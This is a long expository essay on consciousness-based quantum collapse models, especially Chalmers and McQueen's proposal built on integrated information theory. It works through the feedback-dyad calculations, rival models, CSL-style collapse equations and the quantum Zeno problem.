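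Allowing measurement to enter superpositions is more promising, but we then need a new rule for what happens when it does. One rule, Loewer's first option, is that only a definite measurement triggers collapse. But superpositions usually lead to further superpositions, so we have little reason to expect a definite measurement ever to occur.

Chalmers and McQueen conclude that the best way to avoid the problem is to deny that measurement is an observable, and they examine three ways to do so. One is to treat measurement as a classical property that quantum rules don't govern. But a car's position seems as classical as any property, and it is still an observable that changes by passing through superpositions, though these are far too small to notice.

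Another way out is to make measurement a nonphysical, mental property. This does not work for the kind of property dualism that Chalmers and McQueen usually discuss, in which each experience occurs together with exactly one physical state. That physical state either can or cannot enter a superposition, so the same dilemma arises. A dualist could escape by loosening the connection, so that the mind is in a definite state while the brain is in a superposition. The mind would then need laws of its own, which nobody has supplied, and the brain states that directly cause experiences might freeze instead.

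The remaining way is to identify measurement with a feature of the quantum state as a whole, such as how widely it spreads over different positions. Such a feature is not an observable. A state has a definite amount of spread, which can grow smoothly from zero without ever being in a superposition itself. A law could therefore make collapse depend on the degree of superposition, as Penrose's theory does for spacetime curvature.

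### The retreat to approximate resistance

For consciousness, this means that superpositions of experiences can occur but are unstable, and larger ones are more likely to collapse. A superposition is large if it gives substantial amplitudes to very different experiences. A sleeper can now wake, because the brain can pass through superpositions of "asleep" and "awake" without collapsing at every instant. Chalmers and McQueen later propose a collapse equation that makes this precise.

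If collapse removes superpositions of consciousness too quickly, the Zeno effect returns. In the example of the atom, 10,000 checks would leave only about one chance in 4,000 of any change, so a law that comes close to a strict ban can be nearly as bad as the ban itself. If superpositions last too long, people will often look at an instrument without having a single definite experience of its reading. Chalmers and McQueen acknowledge that it is still unknown whether any collapse rate avoids the Zeno effect in practice.

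Approximate resistance also allows consciousness to arise for the first time, which McQueen and Chalmers had been unable to explain in 2016. The universe evolves for a very long time without any collapse. Then the physical correlate of consciousness appears in one term of the superposition, with a tiny amplitude. The state will probably collapse back to one without consciousness, but this happens repeatedly, and eventually an improbable collapse produces a state with consciousness.

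If each episode has a fixed one-in-a-million chance of producing consciousness, the chance that at least one of five million independent episodes will do so is over 99%. Repetition does not help under a strict ban, because episodes can become more frequent only by becoming shorter, and the chance of success in each falls faster than their number rises.

### What would a superposed experience be like?

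If consciousness resists superposition only approximately, superposed experiences must exist. Chalmers and McQueen think that small superpositions of experience may occur in most people most of the time. A superposition is small in this sense if it is brief, involves very similar experiences, or gives one experience nearly all the amplitude. They consider four accounts of what a superposed experience could be.

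Double vision, the most familiar comparison for a superposition of experiences, is a single experience with odd content, like the doubled pointer in the discussion of Wigner's friend. It could therefore be one term in a superposition. Someone with double vision can also report seeing two objects. A person in a superposition of seeing the object at A and seeing it at B would say "at A" or "at B" if speaking triggered collapse, and otherwise she would enter a superposition of saying each. The philosopher Abner Shimony made a similar point in 1963 about blurred vision and indecision.

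There might be two subjects, one who sees the object at A and another who sees it at B. Chalmers and McQueen set this aside as extravagant, because subjects would begin and cease to exist as superpositions formed and collapsed. Defenders of many worlds accept something similar when they say that the observer divides into several versions, but their theory has no collapse that later removes all but one of them.

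A single subject may experience both seeing A and seeing B without experiencing them together, so that there is nothing it is like for her to be in the superposition. This conflicts with the unity thesis, according to which, whenever a person has several experiences, they belong to one overall experience. Chalmers himself has defended this thesis with the philosopher Tim Bayne, but some philosophers reject it because of split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Philosophers disagree about how many subjects or streams of experience such a patient has, and a divided brain is only a distant analogy for a superposition.

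Chalmers and McQueen take most seriously the account on which the superposition of seeing A and seeing B is a new kind of overall experience, which combines the two in a way unknown to us. The amplitudes might determine how much each part contributes. We could not notice or report the combination, for the same reason that the person in the superposition does not report two objects.

To make this less strange, they cite philosophers who think we have experiences outside our attention that we cannot report. The comparison helps only up to a point. Someone who is not attending to a humming refrigerator can turn her attention to it and describe the noise, but no shift of attention would let her describe a superposed experience.

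Loewer argues that a superposition of two conscious states has "no determinate conscious content at all" and is not a "vague amalgam" of the two. He relies on the standard principle that a system has a definite value of a property only if its state contains no other value, however small the amplitude. If this principle and approximate resistance are both correct, most of us may have no determinate experience most of the time. That would violate Loewer's own requirement that a theory leave observers with enough definite experiences to serve as evidence for it. We could not reply that our experiences merely seem definite, because seeming is itself an experience. Defenders of approximate resistance must therefore relax the principle and count an experience as definite when nearly all the amplitude is on it.

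### Does Wigner's motive survive?

Wigner thought superposed awareness was absurd, and concluded that consciousness causes collapse. McQueen and Chalmers still used a version of this argument in 2016. They suggested that we know our own experience directly, and that its nature seems to rule out superpositions in a way that the nature of position does not. If so, we would have an explanation of why collapse happens, as well as a law that describes it.

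This motive fails once the theory allows consciousness to enter brief or low-amplitude superpositions. If superposed experience is impossible, it is impossible at any duration or amplitude, and we have seen that a law enforcing this would stop the mind from changing. If it is possible, Wigner's friend could have been in a superposition before anyone asked him what he saw, and we need some other reason to think he was not.

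Even if superposed experiences are possible, we might think that our own are definite, or very nearly so. Our reports are poor evidence for this, because Wigner's friend would give the same reports in a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen call the need for superposed experiences a "significant cost" of their model. They recommend adopting the idea for now to see whether it is fruitful, as physicists did with superpositions of physical states that they could not picture. The consciousness-causes-collapse thesis keeps its other attractions, such as a non-arbitrary meaning for "measurement" and a physical role for consciousness.

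Chalmers and McQueen also sketch a way to keep experience definite at all times. When the brain enters a superposition of the correlates of two experiences, the person has just one of them, chosen at random with the Born rule's probabilities. The brain collapses to match that experience only after a short delay, which lets the brain pass through the superpositions it needs to change. This would preserve Wigner's intuition, but during the delay two people with identical brain states could have different experiences. The physical correlate of consciousness would then no longer match experience one to one, and a theory could use physical states to predict only the probability of each experience.

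## Using integrated information to say which states are conscious

If superpositions of experience are possible but unstable, a collapse law must specify exactly which physical systems are conscious, since only they trigger collapse. It must also specify exactly which physical states go with which experiences, because two brain states that go with the same experience can stay in superposition. If large superpositions are to collapse sooner than small ones, the law also needs a measure of how much two experiences differ. The everyday word "conscious" is too vague for such a law, as David Albert complained.

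Chalmers and McQueen take their criterion from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. They chose it because it is mathematically exact, is meant to apply to all physical systems, not only brains, assigns a physical correlate to each complete experience, and defines a distance between experiences. They don't claim that IIT is true, and another theory with these features could replace it.

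### What IIT measures

IIT starts from features that its supporters consider obvious in every experience. An experience is informative because it rules out countless others. Experiencing pure darkness, for example, rules out seeing any frame of any film. An experience is also integrated, since seeing a red triangle is more than seeing a colourless triangle plus a shapeless patch of red. Supporters infer that the physical basis of consciousness must have many possible states and work as a whole.

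Kremnizer and Ranchin (2014), in *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse*, describe objects that meet only one of these requirements. A digital camera with a million photodiodes can be in an enormous number of states, but each photodiode reacts to light independently. A million Christmas lights on a single switch act together, but they have only two states, all on or all off.

Φ (phi) is integrated information theory's (IIT's) measure of how much consciousness a system has. To calculate it, we work out how strongly the system's present state constrains its own previous and next states. Then we cut some of the connections between its parts, replace the missing signals with random noise, and see how much of that constraint is lost. Φ is the loss under the cut that causes the smallest loss. A camera's photodiodes don't influence one another, so cutting its sensor in two causes no loss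 and Φ is zero.

According to IIT, a system is conscious only if its Φ is higher than that of every other system that overlaps with it. Without this rule, half of a conscious brain might count as a second conscious being.

Φ measures only how conscious a system is, and equally conscious people can have very different experiences. In the version of IIT that Chalmers and McQueen use, the system's Q-shape (or "qualia shape") determines which experience it has. Each group of units in the system can contribute a weighted point to this shape. The point consists of two probability distributions over the states of the whole system, one for the previous moment and one for the next, given only the group's present state. The weight, written φ, measures how much of the group's influence would disappear if we cut its connections at the least damaging place.

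### Φ and Q-shape for two units

Chalmers and McQueen give the example of a feedback dyad, which consists of two units, A and B, that keep swapping their states. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). A dyad in state 10, with A on and B off, changes to 01 and then back to 10. A dyad in state 00 stays in 00.

IIT 3.0, the version from 2014 on which they rely, compares probability distributions by how much work it takes to turn one into the other. The work is the amount of probability moved, multiplied by the number of units whose state has to change. For state 10, the calculation goes as follows:

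1. **Unit A.** A is on, so B will certainly be on at the next step. If noise replaced A's signal, B would be on or off with equal probability. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving a probability of ½ across one unit, so the effect is worth ½. A is on now because B was on before, which gives another ½ for the cause. The weight φ(A) is the smaller of the two values, ½.
2. **Unit B.** The same reasoning gives φ(B) = ½.
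3. **The pair.** A and B together fix nothing beyond what A fixes about B and B fixes about A. The pair therefore has φ = 0 and drops out of the Q-shape.
4. **The whole system.** Cut the connection from A to B. A no longer affects B, and B's state no longer carries any trace of A's past, so both weights fall to zero. To find Φ, we add up the work of moving each weight from its point to a neutral point, at which all four states are equally likely. This takes ½ for each of the two distributions, and multiplying by the weight gives ½ × (½ + ½) = ½. A and B together make Φ = 1. Cutting the connection from B to A has the same result.

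The numbers for state 00 are identical, so its Φ is also 1, but its Q-shape is different. The table lists the probabilities of the states 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order. In the dyad, the distribution for the previous moment is always the same as the one for the next, so each point needs only one entry.

| Present state | Point for unit A | Point for unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0, ½, 0, ½) | (½, ½, 0, 0) |
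| 00 | (½, 0, ½, 0) | (½, ½, 0, 0) |

B is off in both states, so its point is the same in both. A's point differs because A is on in one state and off in the other. Chalmers and McQueen call a dyad in a superposition of 10 and 00 "Schrödinger's dyad". The two states have equal Φ but different Q-shapes.

Chalmers and McQueen obtain the correct Φ of 1 for the dyad, but they swap the points that the definitions give A and B for state 00. Their printed formula for the distance between two Q-shapes also multiplies by the difference in weights. Since 10 and 00 have equal weights, the formula would put them at distance zero, and a law that ties collapse to distance would then not collapse Schrödinger's dyad. The accompanying description instead defines distance as the work needed to move weight from one point to another, which gives a distance of 1.

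In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026) give the correct Q-shapes for all four states of the dyad. However, they give its Φ in IIT 3.0 as 1 in one place and 2 in another, and they give φ as 1 for each unit. A φ of 1 is the result in bits, because learning the state of a two-state unit removes one bit of uncertainty. The value Φ = 2 comes from the earlier IIT 2.0.

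### Does the dyad have more than one experience?

Even with the arithmetic settled, 10 and 00 may not be different experiences. If we swap the labels "0" and "1" for unit B alone, the Q-shape for 10 becomes the Q-shape for 00. The rule that each unit copies the other then becomes a rule that each takes the opposite of the other's state. The two shapes therefore differ only if it matters which state of a unit we call 0. McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that IIT 3.0 can be read either way on this point, and that the collapse model treats the labels as meaningful.

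The latest version of the theory, IIT 4.0, removes the difference. It describes an experience as a set of distinctions and relations. A distinction is what a group of units specifies about the past and future, and a relation is a link between such specifications. In state 10, A specifies that B was on and will be on, while B specifies that A was off and will be off. McQueen and colleagues calculate that each of these two distinctions contributes 1, and the relation between its past and future halves contributes another 1, so Φ = 4. The pattern is the same in all four states of the dyad, so all four count as the same experience.

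If IIT 4.0 is right, Schrödinger's dyad is not a superposition of experiences, so a law that keeps experience definite would not require it to collapse. The example still shows how a collapse law could work, but the dyad counts as a superposition of conscious states only under a disputed reading of an older version of IIT.

### Three ways to connect integrated information to collapse

Kremnizer and Ranchin were the first of the three pairs to publish a model. They keep the usual idea that collapse gives objects definite positions, but make the rate of collapse depend on what they call quantum integrated information (QII) instead of on size, so two objects of the same size could collapse at very different rates. QII measures how far the state of a whole differs from what we get by describing each part separately. As with Φ, we use the division into parts that makes this difference smallest.

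Three particles in the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2 have no uncertainty as a whole, but each particle on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is one bit of uncertainty. When the whole has no uncertainty, the QII across a cut into two parts is twice the uncertainty of either part, so here it is 2. In the state (|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3, a single particle is 0 with probability ⅔, which is 0.918 bits of uncertainty, so QII is about 1.84. Kremnizer and Ranchin give 1.17 for the second state, which does not follow from their definition.

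A more serious problem with Kremnizer and Ranchin's definition is that it allows every mathematical way of splitting up the system's possible states. For any fully specified state of several particles, at least one of these splits makes QII zero. The definition therefore works only if someone first decides what the physical parts are, as Kremnizer and Ranchin do in their examples.

QII also differs from IIT's Φ. It depends on how the parts are correlated at one moment, whereas Φ depends on how they influence one another over time. The dyad in state 10 has a Φ of 1, but its two units are not correlated, so its QII is zero. In Schrödinger's dyad, only A is in a superposition while B is off, so QII is again zero and, on this model, the superposition would persist.

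Okon and Sebastián (2018) object in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* that a rate of collapse must always have a definite value, whereas properties of quantum systems often lack one. This objection does not seem to apply to QII, which, like the spread of a particle's position, is a feature of the quantum state as a whole and always has a value. Chalmers and McQueen object instead that consciousness would do very little in this model. The amount of consciousness would affect how fast positions become definite, but whether the system was seeing green or blue would make no difference.

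Okon and Sebastián make Φ itself the superposition-resistant property. A system in a superposition of different values of Φ drifts randomly towards one value, with the probabilities that the Born rule gives.

To write a collapse law based on Φ, Okon and Sebastián need a collapse operator, the mathematical object that determines which definite states a collapse can lead to. They assume that one must exist for Φ, on the grounds that every property of a quantum system has an operator, and they suggest basing it on a measure of entanglement. But no operator can measure entanglement, because it would have to assign the value zero to every unentangled state. Any superposition of states with the value zero also has the value zero, and every entangled state is a superposition of unentangled ones, so the operator would assign zero to every state. Okon and Sebastián could avoid this problem by choosing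 a set of definite network states and assigning each its ordinary Φ, but they would then have to justify their choice of states.

Another difficulty is that an observer with a definite Φ might still have a single, stable perception of a pointer in two places at once, which the model would do nothing to remove. Okon and Sebastián argue that natural selection would favour brains that register objects in only one way, either by their positions or by superpositions of positions. A brain that could do both would switch between them at random and gain no reliable information. This explains why we perceive the world in a consistent way, but not why we perceive it by position, which Okon and Sebastián regard as an accident of human brains.

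Chalmers and McQueen make the Q-shape superposition-resistant, so collapse leads to a definite experience and not just a definite amount of consciousness. Their version needs a theory that assigns Q-shapes to quantum states, but IIT was written for classical networks. Its probabilities can depend on both the position and the momentum of a system's parts, which in quantum mechanics never have exact values at the same time. Several researchers have developed quantum versions of IIT, but none yet assigns a Q-shape to every physical state, and Chalmers and McQueen assume a completed version. They also admit that objects may not have definite positions in a state with a definite Q-shape, so they share some of Okon and Sebastián's difficulty.

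| Model | What collapse depends on | What becomes definite | Schrödinger's dyad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremnizer and Ranchin | amount of QII | position | persists |
| Okon and Sebastián | differences in Φ | Φ | persists, if Φ is that of IIT 3.0 |
| Chalmers and McQueen | differences in Q-shape | Q-shape | collapses |

### Is Φ enough on its own?

Chalmers and McQueen think a law based on Φ alone fails. Imagine a person in a dark, isolated room with a screen that can turn green or blue. If the screen is in a superposition of the two colours, the person enters a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. There is no obvious reason why one colour should make her more conscious than the other. If Φ is the same in both cases, nothing triggers collapse, and she remains in a superposition of two different experiences.

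Okon and Sebastián reply that decoherence makes equal values of Φ extremely unlikely. Each result leaves traces in the surroundings that also affect the observer, so her brain ends up in two states that differ in countless small ways besides the colour she sees. Chalmers and McQueen designed the dark room to exclude this, since the screen is the only thing she can perceive there. Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, agrees that the reply is inadequate. He points out that one could even send single pulses of green or blue light straight to the retina, with no large apparatus to leave traces.

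Kent nevertheless defends using a single measure, because he doubts that the two experiences would have equal Φ even in a perfectly isolated room. Green and blue light are unlikely to make the same numbers of retinal cells fire at the same rates, or to send signals along matching paths through the brain. Each colour also evokes its own memories and emotions. Φ depends on all these details, so it should differ at least slightly. Adjusting the brightness of one screen could make the values match only briefly, because brain activity is always changing.

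Kent argues that a slight difference might be enough. In theories that attribute collapse to gravity, a superposition collapses long before any laboratory could detect the difference between the gravitational fields of its component states. He concedes that an underground experiment appears to have ruled out the most natural version of that idea, and that nobody can settle the question for Φ without numbers.

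In Okon and Sebastián's model, the rate of collapse grows with the square of the difference in Φ. Suppose that seeing green and seeing blue differ in Φ by a thousandth of the difference between being awake and being asleep. A superposition of seeing green and seeing blue would then last a million times longer than a superposition of awake and asleep. If the colour superposition has to disappear within a tenth of a second, the other must disappear within a ten-millionth of a second, and the quantum Zeno effect could again keep sleepers from waking. Kent has shown that the green and blue screens do not refute the model, but it still needs a collapse rate that is fast enough to remove superpositions of colour experiences and slow enough to let people wake up.

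Artificial systems are a harder case for Kent, because an engineer can make them exactly symmetrical. He imagines a network that sends signals from a green image to one subnetwork and signals from a blue image to an identical one. Φ is the same for both colours, but IIT assigns the same experience to networks with the same structure, so a superposition of the two would not involve different experiences. Kent thinks this also casts doubt on the original intuition that seeing green and seeing blue have equal Φ. We find that plausible because we imagine that the two experiences are alike except for a swap of colours. But if the underlying brain states were perfectly symmetrical, a theory like IIT would give us no reason to expect two different colours.

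Kent accepts that some artificial systems could have states with equal Φ but different experiences. The dyad is an example if 10 and 00 count as different, because exchanging the two units doesn't turn one state into the other. A law based on Φ alone would let a superposition of two such states last indefinitely. Kent replies that we don't know what this would be like for the system, which might have no experience at all while the superposition lasted. Human brains are too noisy to stay in such a state, so we couldn't have learned this from our own experience.

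I think Kent is right that human experience does not rule out Φ as the only trigger. But Chalmers and McQueen have a second reason for preferring the Q-shape, which Kent recognises his argument does not address. If only Φ triggers collapse, then the felt difference between green and blue, or between pleasure and pain, has no physical effect. Giving consciousness a physical role was one of the main attractions of the consciousness-collapse thesis, and most people would want that role to extend to what an experience is like.

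### The scientific standing of IIT

Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so the evidence for IIT is indirect. Chalmers and McQueen cite studies in which simpler, measurable stand-ins for Φ matched people's level of consciousness, and one in which patterns of integrated information in brain recordings matched what people saw. These results fit IIT, but they would also fit many other theories on which consciousness requires complex, well-connected brain activity.

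The largest direct test so far was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on the predictions in advance. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025. It recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images to compare IIT with global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. IIT correctly predicted that areas at the back of the brain would keep responding for as long as an image was visible. It also predicted that those areas would stay synchronised with one another, but they did not. Some of global workspace theory's predictions failed too, including a burst of activity when the image disappeared. McQueen and colleagues list the study among findings that others have argued are consistent with IIT, which is a generous summary. The predictions concerned where and when brain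 activity occurs, and the study did not measure Φ or Q-shapes, the quantities on which a collapse law would depend.

Some researchers deny that IIT is science. In 2023, 124 of them signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, and critics argued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and other supporters replied in the same journal. One reason for the charge is the "unfolding argument", which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. They argued that for any network with feedback, one can build a network without feedback that responds to every input in the same way. Under IIT, the second network has a Φ of zero, so no test of behaviour could confirm that only the first is conscious.

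The consciousness-collapse thesis would weaken this objection. If Φ or the Q-shape affects collapse, the two networks could behave identically in every ordinary test but differ in whether they can show interference. Combining IIT with a collapse law therefore makes IIT easier to test, although a failed test would not show which of the two was wrong.

Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano raised a more basic objection in 2019, when they argued that Φ is not well defined for physical systems in general. IIT applies to networks of separate units that change in steps. Real matter does not come divided in this way, and many of its properties vary continuously. Even "noise" becomes ambiguous. For a unit with two states, it means a probability of ½ for each. For a moving particle, making all speeds in some range equally likely is not the same as making all energies equally likely, and IIT has no rule for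 choosing between them. Chalmers and McQueen accept the limitation and assume that someone will find a rule for turning physical systems into networks.

McQueen and colleagues' proposal for building the dyad has the same problem. They imagine two photons in optical cables that cross without touching and then loop back. Each photon carries a 0 or a 1 in its polarisation, the direction in which its light wave vibrates. If the units are the photons, each keeps its own polarisation and neither affects the other, so Φ is zero. If the units are two fixed places along the cables, the places exchange polarisations at each step, so the system is a feedback dyad with nonzero Φ.

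They resolve this with a principle from IIT 4.0, "what exists is what exists the most", and choose the description with the higher Φ. The principle was originally a way to choose between overlapping groups of units, so using it to choose the units themselves extends it considerably. This extension also seems to make conscious systems very common, since any two objects that regularly trade places could form a dyad in the same sense.

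## The collapse equation and the number of terms it needs

Chalmers and McQueen need an equation that describes how a superposition of two Q-shapes collapses to one of them, faster when the two experiences differ more. They adapt one from continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), a collapse theory in which random noise steadily drives superpositions of mass density to one value. The physicist Philip Pearle developed CSL to describe collapse as a gradual physical process that does not depend on measurement. Its mathematics also works for other properties, so Chalmers and McQueen can replace mass density with Q-shape. Making the speed of collapse depend on how much the experiences differ is much harder.

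### A fair game between two states

Pearle (1999), in *Collapse Models*, explains the idea with a game called gambler's ruin. One gambler has $36 and another has $64. They toss a fair coin, the loser pays the winner a dollar, and they play until one of them has all the money. Let P(X) be the chance that the first gambler eventually wins when he holds X dollars. After the next toss he will hold either X − 1 or X + 1, so

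P(X) = ½P(X − 1) + ½P(X + 1)

P(X) therefore rises in equal steps. Since P(0) = 0 and P(100) = 1, P(X) must be X/100, and the first gambler wins 36% of the time.

The superposition 0.6|a⟩ + 0.8|b⟩ has squared amplitudes of 0.36 and 0.64. If random noise keeps shifting squared amplitude between the two states, without favouring either, until one state has all of it, the particle ends up at a in 36% of cases and at b in 64%, as the Born rule requires.

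The general equation for this kind of collapse is

dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ (C − ⟨C⟩) dW − (λ/2)(C − ⟨C⟩)² dt] ψ

where dψ is the change in the state ψ during a short time dt. C is the collapse operator. It assigns a number to each of the definite states to which collapse can lead, say a₁ to one and a₂ to the other, and ⟨C⟩ is the average of the numbers, weighted by the current squared amplitudes. The constant λ sets the overall speed. The three terms do different jobs:

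- −(i/ħ)H dt is ordinary Schrödinger evolution.
- √λ (C − ⟨C⟩) dW brings in the noise, dW, which is equally likely to be positive or negative at each instant. When it is positive, states with above-average numbers gain amplitude and the others lose it. When it is negative, the reverse happens.
- −(λ/2)(C − ⟨C⟩)² dt keeps the squared amplitudes adding up to one.

If p is the squared amplitude of the state with the number a₁, the two new terms change it by

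dp = 2√λ (a₁ − a₂) p(1 − p) dW

The noise averages to zero, so p stays the same on average. The changes in p are largest when p is ½ and shrink as p approaches 0 or 1. If a₁ and a₂ are equal, p doesn't change at all.

On this account, the way the noise happens to fluctuate determines the result of a measurement. Pearle leaves the noise itself for a future theory to explain.

### How fast interference disappears

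Nobody can observe the noise directly, so experimenters see only its average effect over many runs. To find this, we multiply the two amplitudes together and average the product over all possible noises. Pearle (2012), in *Collapse Miscellany*, shows that this average, on which interference depends, shrinks over time as e^(−Γt), with

Γ = (λ/2)(a₁ − a₂)²

In the experiment with two half-silvered mirrors, every photon arrived at detector 1 as long as the superposition survived. If a collapse operator assigned the numbers a₁ and a₂ to the two paths, the probability of arriving at detector 1 would become ½(1 + e^(−Γt)), where t is the time the photon spends on the paths. This probability would fall from one towards a half as t increased, just as it does under decoherence.

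Interference that fades at the predicted rate would not prove that anything had collapsed. Pearle describes a different noise that randomly shifts the phases of the two amplitudes but never changes their sizes. It produces exactly the same average as the collapse noise does, yet leaves every photon in an equal superposition.

A theory can use several collapse operators at once, each with its own noise. They must commute, which means here that the same states are definite for all of them. If the operators assign the numbers a₁, b₁, c₁ and so on to one state, and a₂, b₂, c₂ and so on to the other, the rates simply add up:

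Γ = (λ/2)[(a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)² + (c₁ − c₂)² + …]

By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum in brackets is the squared distance between two points with these numbers as coordinates. The rate of collapse therefore depends on how far apart the operators place the two states.

CSL has one operator for every point in space, and the number each operator assigns is the mass near its point. For an object in a superposition of two places, these numbers differ more if the object is heavier, so heavy objects collapse quickly and single particles hardly collapse at all. *Dynamical Wave Function Collapse* (2007) uses the standard values: λ is 10⁻¹⁶ per second, and "near" means within about a hundred-thousandth of a centimetre.

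### Following Schrödinger's dyad to an outcome

Chalmers and McQueen replace the masses with the entries of a Q-shape. For the feedback dyad, these entries are probabilities of the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11 at the previous and the next moment. Each entry gets its own operator. Chalmers and McQueen define the number that the operator assigns to a state as twice the entry times the weight φ of the entry's group of units.

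Schrödinger's dyad is in the state (|10⟩ + |00⟩)/√2. Only unit A's point differs between the two terms. It is (0, ½, 0, ½) for 10 and (½, 0, ½, 0) for 00, so all four entries change by ½. The same four entries appear once for the previous moment and once for the next, which makes eight. Since A has a weight of ½, each of the eight operators assigns numbers that differ by 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. If every operator has its own independent noise, the rate is

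Γ = (λ/2) × 8 × (½)² = λ

When the dyad's next swap turns 10 into 01, the rate stays the same, because 01 and 00 also differ in eight entries.

Both terms start with a squared amplitude of ½. In the first 0.01/λ, the noise typically moves about 0.07 from one term to the other, in either direction. Once one term has reached 0.95, a typical change over an equal interval is only about 0.013, so the larger term seldom becomes the smaller one. By time 5/λ, less than 1% of the original interference remains. Over many runs, half the dyads end up with A's point from state 10 and half with A's point from state 00. If a particle's position was entangled with the dyad, that position becomes definite at the same time.

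Chalmers and McQueen want the rate to depend on IIT's own measure of distance, the work needed to turn one Q-shape into another. They propose doing this by correlating the noises, but don't give the details. It is unclear how this would work, because each noise belongs to a single entry, while the distance is between whole Q-shapes.

The equation also covers only superpositions in which the system has the same units and connections in every term. It does not apply to a brain in a superposition of having and not having formed a new connection. Chalmers and McQueen leave such cases for later work.

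### Neither too fast nor too slow

The theory does not fix the value of λ. If λ is too small, large superpositions of consciousness are common, and Chalmers and McQueen call the model slow-collapse. In a fast-collapse model, such superpositions are rare. Chalmers and McQueen find slow collapse hard to reconcile with introspection. They also see less reason to prefer it to many worlds, where a person's consciousness is in large superpositions all the time.

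If λ is too large, the quantum Zeno effect returns. We can see this by adding collapse between the two states of the laser-driven atom, with frequency Ω. Okon and Sebastián point out that such an equation combines Schrödinger evolution with collapse, so the atom need not freeze completely. But when Γ is much larger than Ω, the atom changes state at a rate of only about Ω²/(2Γ).

Suppose the change would take a tenth of a second without collapse. If superpositions last about a millisecond, the average wait for a change is about two seconds. If they last a microsecond, the wait is 34 minutes, and if a nanosecond, more than three weeks. A brain is far more complicated than a two-state atom, so these figures show only how the wait grows as collapse speeds up.

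CSL has a similar problem. *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* (2026) excludes the lowest values of λ because collapse would be too slow to explain measurement. λ also has an upper limit from searches for the heat and radiation that collapse should produce.

Making the collapse rate depend on how much experiences differ helps with both dangers. If someone wakes up through a hundred equal steps, and the collapse operators space those steps evenly along a line, neighbouring experiences differ by only a hundredth as much as deep sleep and full wakefulness. A superposition of neighbours then lasts 10,000 times longer than a superposition of the two extremes. The brain could pass gradually from one experience to the next, while any superposition of "asleep" and "awake" would disappear quickly. This works only if superpositions of similar experiences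 collapse slowly and superpositions of very different ones collapse quickly.

### Why one operator is not enough

McQueen and colleagues proved in March 2026 that a single collapse operator cannot generally achieve this. One operator assigns one number to each experience, so it places all experiences along a line.

The feedback dyad is enough to show the problem. State 00 differs from 01 in one unit's point and from 10 in the other's, while 01 and 10 differ in both. Suppose 00 has the lowest number. Since 01 and 10 are equally different from 00, their numbers must be equally far above its number, and therefore the same. A superposition of 01 and 10 would then never collapse, even though they differ as much as any two states of the dyad. The same contradiction appears whichever state has the lowest number.

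We could instead ensure that very different experiences always get very different numbers, and accept that some similar experiences will too. McQueen and colleagues look for the smallest numbers that would do this. One solution assigns 2 to state 00, 0 to 01, 4 to 10 and 6 to 11. The experiences in 00 and 01 differ as much as those in 01 and 11, but the numbers differ by 2 in the first pair and by 6 in the second. Because the rate depends on the square of this difference, a superposition of the second pair disappears nine times as fast.

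A system with four possible experiences, each equally different from the other three, needs three operators. Two operators place the experiences in a plane, where three of them can sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The only point in the plane equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is closer to the corners than they are to each other. The fourth experience therefore has to sit above the centre, forming a tetrahedron, and this takes a third operator. In the same way, a hundred equally different experiences would need 99 operators.

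The four Q-shapes that McQueen and colleagues print for the dyad form a square, not another tetrahedron as they write. The straight-line distance is √2 between the Q-shapes of states that differ in one unit (the square's sides) and 2 between those of states that differ in both (its diagonals). A square is two-dimensional, so two operators are enough for the dyad. One could register whether A is on, and the other whether B is on.

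### How many operators the theory uses

Chalmers and McQueen's model has far more than one operator. A system of n two-state units contains 2ⁿ − 1 groups of units, and each group contributes one object for the previous moment and one for the next. In the quantum version of IIT, each object is a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns. The model has one operator for each entry, so the total is 2^(2n+1)(2ⁿ − 1), which is 96 for two units and 896 for three.

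McQueen and colleagues add a separate operator for the weight of each group, which gives 99 operators for two units. They also count operators for the classical version of IIT, where plain lists of probabilities replace the tables. In that version, two units with two states each need 27 operators, and three units with three states each need 385.

Only 24 of these 96 operators are needed. Collapse leads to states whose Q-shapes contain only ordinary probabilities, which fill only the diagonal of each table. The other entries are zero in these states, so the operators for those entries have no effect.

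The remaining operators also overlap. Two units have at most four fully distinguishable states, and four points always fit in three dimensions. In general, n two-state units with fixed connections have at most 2ⁿ such states, so 2ⁿ − 1 suitably chosen operators can reproduce every collapse rate the full set gives.

| Two-state units | Operators in Chalmers and McQueen's formula | Operators that can have an effect | Most that one system needs |
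|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 24 | 3 |
| 3 | 896 | 112 | 7 |
| 10 | about 2.1 billion | about 2.1 million | 1,023 |

McQueen and colleagues accept that a small set of operators can fit a particular system. They object that each new system would need its own tailor-made set, and that we would have no general principle for choosing the operators.

Switching to IIT 4.0 does not remove the difficulty. In that version, relations partly make up an experience, and even small systems have many of them. McQueen and colleagues cite a three-unit system with 60 relations and a five-unit system with more than 13,000. They argue that changing any one relation changes the experience, so the theory needs an operator for every independent relation.

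For a single system with fixed connections, this overstates the number. Five two-state units have only 32 distinguishable states, so they never need more than 31 operators, however many relations we use to describe them. The larger number becomes relevant if the connections can also be in superposition, because there are many more states to distinguish. Chalmers and McQueen's equation does not yet cover such cases, but a complete theory would have to.

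### How much does this damage the theory?

Chalmers and McQueen's model uses many operators, so the proof about a single operator does not refute it. Having many operators is not a serious objection in itself, since CSL has infinitely many. CSL is still simple because one short rule, "take the mass near this point", generates them all.

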